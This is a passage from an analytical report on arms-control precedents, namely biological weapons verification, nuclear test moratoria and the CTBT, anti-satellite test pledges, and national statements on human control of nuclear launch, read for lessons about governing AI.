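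The outside world got a strong clue in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Several American scientists found that plausible, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons.

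Meselson was able to take a team to the city in 1992. The researchers interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on each day before they fell ill. On Monday 2 April, most of them had been in a narrow strip running south from a military microbiology compound, and weather records show that the wind was blowing in that direction. Livestock had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat would not have killed people and animals in a straight line downwind of the compound. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

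In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak and that Russia had inherited an offensive programme, and he ordered the programme to end. That September, Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and outsiders never got into Russia's main military laboratories. Since 2021 the American government has accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

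### Thirty years of talks on verification

These revelations persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspections. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would probably miss a state determined to cheat, because a weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant, and that visits would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier, but the talks collapsed.

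Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties created a working group on seven topics, including compliance and national implementation. The group was due to adopt a final report in December 2025 but could not complete the work, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded. Richard Guthrie, who runs CBW Events, has followed the convention's meetings since 2006.

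The group met again in August 2026. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned that biology was advancing faster than the negotiations and mentioned reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. By the end of the week delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

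The talks are further from agreement than that figure suggests. The group works by consensus, and agreement on a paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. On the export of biological materials and technology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found a deep split between states that want easier access and states that want to keep the right to refuse it. The nearly finished paragraphs on verification deal with what future discussions might cover, so they would not give inspectors a right to enter any site even if every delegation accepted them.

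The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. The following review conference is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reported that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie himself considered the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, because investigations of alleged use would fall within its remit.

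### Did the renunciation make the treaty possible?

Nixon's government meant the renunciation to help the treaty. It adopted both policies in one memorandum, and Kissinger told a British diplomat about the decision the day before the announcement. But the treaty negotiations also influenced the renunciation. Britain's draft came first, and Yost's letter shows that the coming debate at the United Nations put pressure on Washington to decide. Without those negotiations, the review might have taken longer or ended with the United States keeping its weapons.

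The more sceptical reading is that the United States gave up only what it no longer valued and got little assurance in return. The declassified record supports the first claim, if "no longer valued" means redundant for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States was in something close to the two-state example's harmony game, where restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. The convention was shallow for the United States in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it required little that Nixon had not already ordered, but it was deep for the Soviet Union, which violated it.

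Nixon's renunciation may not have reassured the Soviet Union about the United States. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret weapons programme. If Soviet leaders believed those reports, they had reason to dismiss the announcement as a trick, and neither it nor the convention gave them a way to check.

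These two readings are more compatible than they first appear. A government that still relied on its biological weapons would have wanted proof that its rival's were gone, and the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections on its territory until the 1980s. Because the United States had decided to stop anyway, it could accept a ban it could not verify. This made a quick treaty possible, but one without inspections. The United States might have kept its arsenal as a bargaining chip and held out for better terms, but given the Soviet attitude, there would probably have been no treaty for many years. Both sides kept their chemical weapons, and a treaty banning those came only in 1993.

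### What each instrument was worth

Without the convention, the United States would probably still have stayed out of biological weapons, since it had already done so through one change of president, but other states would have had no obligation to it to do the same. The Soviet programme would have been alarming but not a breach of any agreement to disarm, and Britain and the United States would have had a much weaker basis for demanding its end after the first defector exposed it in 1989. Dozens of governments that never had such weapons, and so had nothing to renounce, would not have taken on the convention's duty to stop their citizens from making them. CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as commentators had feared. This is plausible, but the convention's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons'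 drawbacks, which had put Nixon off before there was a treaty.

Without the renunciation, the American stockpile would have lasted at least until the convention's deadline at the end of 1975, and the convention would probably have come later. But once the convention was in force, the United States could have withdrawn Nixon's statement with little effect, because the convention covered the same weapons and was harder to leave.

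The convention relies on national law and policy to reach private laboratories, and it leaves each government to judge how far its own defensive research may go. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents, to learn how well it would work. American officials considered this defensive. Critics answered that Article I bans devices designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes and makes no exception for defensive tests. No international body had the authority to settle the question, so in practice the US government set its own limits on such work.

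## Nuclear and anti-satellite tests: national moratoria with and without a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention replaced Nixon's renunciation after little more than five years. No treaty has fully replaced national commitments on nuclear tests yet. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all of them, is still not in force, so the main nuclear powers have stopped testing under moratoria that each declared for itself. No treaty specifically covers missile tests against satellites, and the only commitments against them are national pledges.

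### Moratoria that did not last

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain each announced a halt to nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. They had no signed agreement and no inspectors, but from early November none of them tested for almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing if it gave notice, and in February 1960 France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It began within days and set off more than 50 bombs by the end of the year, including the largest in history.

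A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have started preparing while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President John F. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium that nobody could inspect.

Kennedy sought a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025). In 1963 they and Britain settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from far away. Testing then moved underground. Of the 2,056 tests the association counted up to 2017, 1,528 were underground.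 France and China did not join the treaty. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests, that nobody could verify the halt well enough, and that a country relying on nuclear weapons had to test them. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times and let a private group of American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and in February 1987 the Soviet Union resumed its own.

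### The halt of the 1990s

The United States did match the next Soviet moratorium. A protest movement in Kazakhstan pressed Moscow to close the test site there, and in October 1991 the Soviet government announced a one-year halt. American campaigners persuaded members of Congress to propose a matching one, which passed in 1992 as part of a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly and vowed to rescind it, but he lost the election a month later. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the moratorium in July 1993. Britain had to stop as well because it tested in Nevada.

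Moscow twice halted nuclear testing unilaterally. Washington refused to join the first halt in 1985 but matched the second in 1992, when the Cold War was over and supporters of a test halt had a majority in Congress. A unilateral halt can lead other states to follow, but the state that goes first cannot count on it.

The American moratorium was also a conditional statute, which prohibited tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the prohibition, and the United States has since refrained as a matter of policy. Congress presumably had Russia and China in mind, but the words "a foreign state" covered any country. A conditional commitment on AI could lapse in the same way if its drafters do not specify which states' actions would end it.

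France and China stopped testing later. France had suspended its tests in 1992, and in May 1995 it agreed to exercise "utmost restraint", according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*. It then carried out six more underground tests, the last in January 1996. China kept testing until July 1996. Both stopped just before negotiations on a complete ban ended, which suggests that the coming treaty influenced their timing.

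### The treaty and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so India was able to block the final draft. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), published by a federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, called this an unusual way to conclude a disarmament treaty.

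The change of forum got round India's veto on the treaty's text, but the treaty still cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Some nuclear powers insisted on the list because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel were free to test. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, put the number of ratifications at 179 in November 2026, but only 35 of them come from the 44. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

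The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the country could maintain its warheads without tests or that the monitoring network, then unfinished, would detect secret tests. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, says experience has since shown that the country can maintain its warheads without tests and that the network can detect explosions large enough to matter militarily.

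Even so, the United States is still a signatory, so it has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification, and in 2025 the United States told the UN that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification. Because of the word "currently", the 2025 statement is probably not the clear refusal that would end the duty, though a government that wanted to test could argue otherwise.

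### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna without waiting for all 44 states to ratify. The commission is building a network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Seismic stations detect shocks in the ground, while others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. A fourth kind detects radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. In November 2026 the commission's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in the interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states entertain a return to nuclear testing") that more than 90 per cent of the network was ready.

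The network detected all six North Korean tests. Its designers wanted it to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth, and it can now detect explosions of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and still sends their data to Vienna. It brought the last one into service in December 2023, weeks after withdrawing its ratification.

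The treaty provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and, as a last resort, on-site inspections, but until it enters into force only remote monitoring is available. In November 2026 about 250 experts practised such an inspection in the Namibian desert, with one team playing the inspectors and another the inspected state. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported that it was the third such exercise in the organisation's 30 years.

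The difference matters most for small explosions. The Arms Control Association reproduced a 2002 assessment by the US National Academy of Sciences of what states could learn from tests of various sizes. A test below a tenth of a tonne of TNT equivalent would probably escape detection, but an experienced nuclear power would learn little from it. With tests from 10 tonnes up to one or two thousand tonnes, a state could sometimes avoid detection and partly develop the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. Larger tests, which new thermonuclear designs would probably need, are hard to hide. The network therefore limits the size of the tests a state can hide, but does not rule out secret testing.

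### The moratoria under strain, 2023 to 2026

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, citing the fact that the United States had never ratified it. *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing for diplomats (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), reports that Russia remained a signatory and kept the national laws that implement the treaty. Russia also said it was ready to test if the United States did so first.

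At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested Trump meant experiments without a nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty allows. The same week, 174 states backed the UN's annual resolution in support of the treaty, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

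In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave a different explanation. He said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese nuclear tests "in violation of their respective moratoria" (quoted in Schneider 2026, *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*). DiNanno accused China of conducting a test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and of muffling the shock by setting off the device in a large underground chamber. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reported that the United States also believed China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. The Academy thought a state could both hide a test in that range and learn something from it.

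The evidence for the 2020 test is thin. A seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near the site, which American officials consider a single explosion. Floyd said that his network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far too weak for it to identify their cause. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images. China called the accusation "outright lies". If the treaty had been in force in 2020, inspectors might have settled the matter then, but doing so more than six years later would be much harder.

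Christopher Yeaw, DiNanno's colleague, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the treaty is a "fig leaf" if the organisation cannot detect small tests from which a nuclear power can still learn something. This criticism is fair to make of remote monitoring, but less fair to make of the treaty. The treaty provides for inspections to address this problem, and the United States has helped to keep it out of force.

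In March 2026 DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). The United States did set off a large explosion in Nevada that year, but with conventional explosives. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the purpose was to improve the detection of tests hidden in underground chambers. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi* noted that in October the government still had not made clear whether nuclear explosions would follow.

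Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged the nuclear powers in November to respect their "voluntary national moratoria" and promised proportionate countermeasures if anyone tested, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026).

The moratorium had therefore survived a year of threats, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the United States may not have been able to test within a year. The Arms Control Association estimated that the country would need at least 18 months to prepare even a simple demonstration test, and at least 36 months to prepare one that yielded useful data.

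The United States and Russia now both say their restraint depends on the other's. In the assurance game of the two-state example, such restraint lasts while each side thinks the other is probably keeping to it. Even a false accusation can end it if the accuser believes it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) therefore urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites without waiting for the treaty. Equipment that measures neutrons could show whether an experiment had set off a chain reaction. American officials have periodically proposed similar checks, according to New Paradigms Forum's *On Nuclear Testing and Outer Space Security*.

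### When a public promise binds a state

A moratorium can be more than a policy. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over its continuing atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. The Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the case continued, but France carried out two more series of tests.

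During 1974, French officials said repeatedly that the atmospheric tests were ending. In June, the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests once that summer's series was complete. The president repeated the message in a letter to New Zealand's prime minister and at a press conference. The foreign minister did so at the UN General Assembly, and the defence minister did so on television. Australia's attorney-general, quoted in ICJ (1974), complained that a plan to test underground was not a promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, and that Australia had no protection "in legal terms" if France changed its mind.

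The Court disagreed, by nine votes to six. According to the ICJ's official summary, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, a state that publicly declares an intention to be bound can bind itself even if it receives nothing in return and no other state accepts the promise. France had addressed the whole world and had to assume that other states might rely on its words, so good faith required it to keep them. It had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider. Since France now had a duty to stop testing, Australia and New Zealand had what they wanted and the Court had nothing left to decide.

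The reasoning was convenient for the judges. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgment, observed that the Court chose not to confront whether the tests were illegal, and that France might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. France kept its word and never tested in the atmosphere again, but its promise covered only atmospheric tests. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, and the Court refused because its judgment had concerned only the atmosphere.

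The International Law Commission's Guiding Principles of 2006 built on this case. Beyond the requirements of a competent authority, clear terms and a will to be bound, they contain several rules that matter in practice:

- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always commit their state. Other officials can do so only within their own field and if they have the authority.
- A declaration may be oral or written, and a state may address it to one country or to the whole world.
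- Anyone interpreting it must consider the circumstances and how other states reacted, and must read it narrowly if its scope is in doubt.
- The state may not revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration says about ending it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

A typical AI safety statement would not meet these conditions. A president's speech satisfies the rule on authority, but a promise to develop AI "responsibly" does not specify any act that another state could demand or forbid. The UK AI Safety Institute's pledge to study bias was more specific, but it described an agency's work programme, and nothing suggests that Britain intended it as an obligation to other countries. Many AI summit texts also deliberately avoid the language of obligation.

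A president could make a qualifying statement by declaring to all states that no developer in the country's territory will train a model above a stated compute threshold before a stated date, and that the country considers itself legally bound. A court could still decide from the circumstances that the statement was not binding. In 1986 the ICJ refused to hold Mali to a remark its president had made in an interview about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. A court might reason the same way about a US promise aimed mainly at China. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so another state would probably have no court in which to sue them.

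### Which instrument stopped the nuclear tests?

Fewer than a dozen nuclear tests have taken place since the test-ban treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 before. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed, carried out all the confirmed ones. The treaty may have restrained its signatories, but the record also fits von Stein's suspicion that treaties screen their members, since states that still wanted to test had reason not to sign.

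The American and Russian moratoria began before formal talks on the treaty, so they would have begun without it. But France and China might have tested for longer, and there would be no common monitoring network and probably no shared understanding of what a test is. The nuclear powers understood the treaty to ban even the smallest explosive chain reaction, whereas a state can define its own moratorium as it likes. The nuclear powers' support for the test ban treaty also helped to persuade other countries in 1995 to extend indefinitely the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons.

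Without the moratoria, most of the treaty's signatories would have behaved no differently, because they had no bombs to test. For thirty years, only the duty that comes with signature would have restrained the nuclear powers, and even that would not have applied to India and Pakistan, which have not signed. The moratoria have therefore upheld the norm against testing where it mattered most, among states with nuclear weapons, but they have done so under favourable conditions. American laboratories consider tests unnecessary for maintaining the arsenal, and the United States has data from 1,030 past tests, against China's 45. China would probably learn more than the United States if testing resumed. It is harder to say whether the moratoria would survive if one of these governments came to believe that it needed to test.

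### The anti-satellite pledge

An American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific disabled several satellites in 1962. The 1963 treaty ended such tests for its parties, but it did not cover missiles that destroy a satellite by hitting it. China destroyed one of its own satellites this way in 2007, as did the United States in 2008 and India in 2019. In November 2021 a Russian missile broke an old Soviet satellite into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

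In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from the Earth to its target without entering orbit. The pledge has no end date and does not depend on what others do. Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Australia, France and other countries made the same pledge within the year, and more than 35 states had made it by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States had made the pledge.

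The US pledge is clearer than most AI statements and might come close to meeting the Guiding Principles. But a vice president announced it, and vice presidents are not among the officials who can always bind a state. The United States also presented it as a norm of responsible behaviour, which suggests a political commitment rather than a legal one.

Russia and China objected that the pledge restricts too little. A state that makes it may still develop anti-satellite missiles, stockpile them, test them without hitting anything, and use them in a war. In their view, the United States was giving up tests it had already completed, much as it had given up biological weapons it no longer valued. They want a treaty, and they submitted a draft to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The draft would ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against other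 parties' space objects.

The United States objected that the draft has no means of verification and lets states build and test ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which Russia and China were developing. It also considered a "weapon in space" hard to define, since a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. The draft has made no progress in the Conference on Disarmament, which needs consensus even to start negotiations.

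Both criticisms are largely correct, since the pledge does not restrict the weapons themselves and the draft treaty omits the tests that have produced the debris. Each side prefers the instrument that would disadvantage its rival more, which resembles the competition between instruments that Shaffer and Pollack described. The disagreement is not really about legal form, because Russia has for years promoted its own voluntary pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space.

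The lack of a binding treaty against destructive anti-satellite tests has limited participation much more than verification. A treaty would add a legal duty and, if Russia, China and India joined, would cover them too. It would help verification less than a nuclear test ban does, because any country with good radar can detect the debris from a destroyed satellite.

Withdrawing the pledges against destructive anti-satellite tests might change little at first. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and none of the countries that followed its pledge had ever done so. No state carried out another destructive test in the three years after Harris announced the US pledge, but such tests were already rare, and Russia, China and India had their own reasons to avoid debris that threatens their satellites. The pledge mainly gives other governments a precise standard for judging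 the next country that tests, although Russia, China and India, the three most likely to test, never accepted it.

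## Human control of nuclear launch: parallel national statements without a treaty

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the principle that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, but no treaty requires them to act on it. Each government chose its own wording, and the statements differ on how much of the process before a launch people must control. By contrast, the states that gave up destructive anti-satellite tests all renounced the same act, which radar can detect.

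### From a warning to a launch

Satellites and radars detect signs of an attack, staff judge whether the signs are real, planners prepare possible responses, a leader chooses one and crews carry out the order. The equipment, procedures and people that connect these steps make up a state's nuclear command, control and communications. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems involved, according to retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

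For weapons in general, the Pentagon counts a human as "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, but it can act without their approval. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) explained that in nuclear practice, being "in the loop" has historically included checking information from warning systems and dealing with technical faults, as well as giving the final order.

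In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He had no authority to launch anything, but his judgement mattered because he assessed the warning for the people who did. A rule requiring human control over only the final launch decision would allow a government to replace him with software.

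Accounts differ on how much these systems already use AI. Participants at a Washington workshop in February 2025 said that the United States used older, rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. The two accounts may differ mainly in what they count as AI. US plans are clearer. The head of US Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority.

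### What each government promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet reviewed in July 2026, collects the main statements. Britain promised in June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems.

That August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the warning and advice a leader receives. Shanahan pointed out that the paper does not mention AI. The three governments presented the promise as long-standing policy.

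The Biden administration kept this scope in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but promised to keep a human "in the loop" instead of promising "control and involvement". The promise covered the president's decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

Congress later put a related principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the need for "positive human actions" when officers carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The policy does not cover the information the president relies on to make that decision. A president cannot revoke the statute alone, but "should not" is weak wording for a law.

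In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only one of these statements that two rivals issued together, and it covers only that decision.

A year later, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that called it essential for people to bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep control of all relevant weapons systems. "Ultimate responsibility" refers to who answers for a launch, not who examined the evidence for it.

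Russia and the United States both addressed human control of nuclear weapons in their national reports to the 2026 Review Conference. Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation). The Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". This kept "informing" from the earlier US wording but dropped "all actions critical to". The change may only be a shortening, but having a single person somewhere in the process could satisfy the new wording more easily than the old.

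India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has said it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Pakistan, Britain, France and the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the wording of the 2022 working paper.

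Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found no clear official position from either country.

### A launch that a person approves

Suppose one AI system classifies signals as a missile attack and another ranks four possible responses. The leader has six minutes to decide. She orders the top-ranked response, and officers carry it out.

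The time pressure is realistic. Some states keep the option of launching on warning, before enemy warheads have landed, which Shanahan noted can leave only minutes to decide. Neighbouring states may have even less time. When India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

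People under such pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. Participants at the Washington workshop heard that people will follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, added that a software-generated list of options may leave out the more creative ones. The leader in the example might therefore never learn of a fifth response.

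The table compares the statements on a plain reading.

| Statement | What must be human | Does this launch break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Political control of the weapons | No |
| Britain, France and the US, August 2022 | All critical actions in informing and executing the decision | Yes, unless people checked the warning and the options |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, with a human "in the loop" | Yes, unless people checked and approved them |
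| US Congress, section 1638 | Execution of the order | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use | No |
| China, November 2025 | Ultimate responsibility, and control of weapons systems | No, unless warning software is part of a weapons system |
| US report, 2026 | Informing and executing the decision | Yes, if nobody stood between the software and the president |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement | Arguable |
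| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| Pakistan | "Meaningful" control of the decision | Arguable, given the time available |

Whether the launch breaks the 2022 working paper depends on what happened before the leader saw the warning. People were involved in informing the decision if trained officers compared the AI's conclusion with the radar data and had the power to reject it, but not if the conclusion went straight to the leader's screen. Because the three governments have not defined "involvement" or "critical", a government defending its launch could still argue that the leader's own reading of the screen was human involvement, or that ranking the options was not a critical action.

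Most of the other statements allow the launch even if nobody checked anything. The Lima affirmation is among the easiest to satisfy, because a person did decide to launch. Its brevity probably helped the two presidents agree on it.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposed a stricter standard, under which leaders must at least know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. Six minutes might not be enough for that. The standard therefore affects launch on warning as well as AI, which makes it harder to accept for governments that rely on that option.

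### What the statements achieved

In about four years, states as hostile to each other as India and Pakistan, or the United States and Russia, endorsed human control of nuclear launch without a negotiating conference or ratification. The Trump administration also repeated the Biden administration's commitment, even though it revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Leaders have their own reasons to promise human control of nuclear launch. A president who let software decide on nuclear war would give up the greatest power of the office and gain little, even if a rival did the same. The final launch decision is therefore close to the harmony game in the two-state example, where each state is better off showing restraint whatever the other does.

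Restraint could be harder in the steps before the launch decision. Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to use AI to process information faster, for what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". A state that insisted on slow human checks might fear that its rival would react first. Only some of the seven states have promised anything about these earlier steps. The principle they all share is shallow, in Downs and colleagues' terms, because it covers the decision itself, where restraint requires them to give up little.

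Even the easy commitment, to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, may not be permanent. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the technology was not yet fully studied. Su and colleagues rightly quoted him as evidence of Russian caution, but better technology would weaken his argument.

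### What the statements lack

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines on how states may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have their own forum, the P5 process. They met in Casablanca before the 2026 NPT conference, but diplomats did not expect a joint statement, as Liang and Flatoff reported in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*.

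Governments have not settled the details in their own policies either. Participants in the Washington workshop knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command. They also pointed out that a state can give its leaders more time to decide in other ways, such as changing its doctrine, and that nobody had compared the risks of those options with the risks of using AI.

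Outsiders cannot verify any of the promises. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but no satellite can show whether an officer examined a warning or merely passed it on. Even if every promise were kept, a government that wrongly believed its rival had connected warning sensors to an automatic launch might feel pressed to strike early. Shanahan warned that the mere perception of reduced human oversight could be destabilising.

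The statements also do not create clear legal duties under the International Law Commission's principles on unilateral declarations. Biden and Xi affirmed a "need", which is an opinion and not obviously a promise. India's wording is firmer, but it came from the foreign secretary, a civil servant who, unlike the foreign minister, is not among the officials who can always bind a state. Britain's "we will ensure" comes closest to a promise, but it appears in a domestic strategy document.

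### Two attempts at a common text

In autumn 2025, Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The draft, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), called for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until states had eliminated nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December.

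France, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution. Every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The votes show that governments which had voluntarily endorsed human control did not want others to demand it of them, even in a non-binding resolution. They do not prove that those governments' own statements were insincere, because the resolution covered whole command systems, which is more than most of them had promised, and tied human control to disarmament.

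The NPT Review Conference discussed human control of nuclear launch in New York in April and May 2026. Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, backed versions of a text on human control. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was dropped from the draft (Sethi and Samudra, 2026, *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*).

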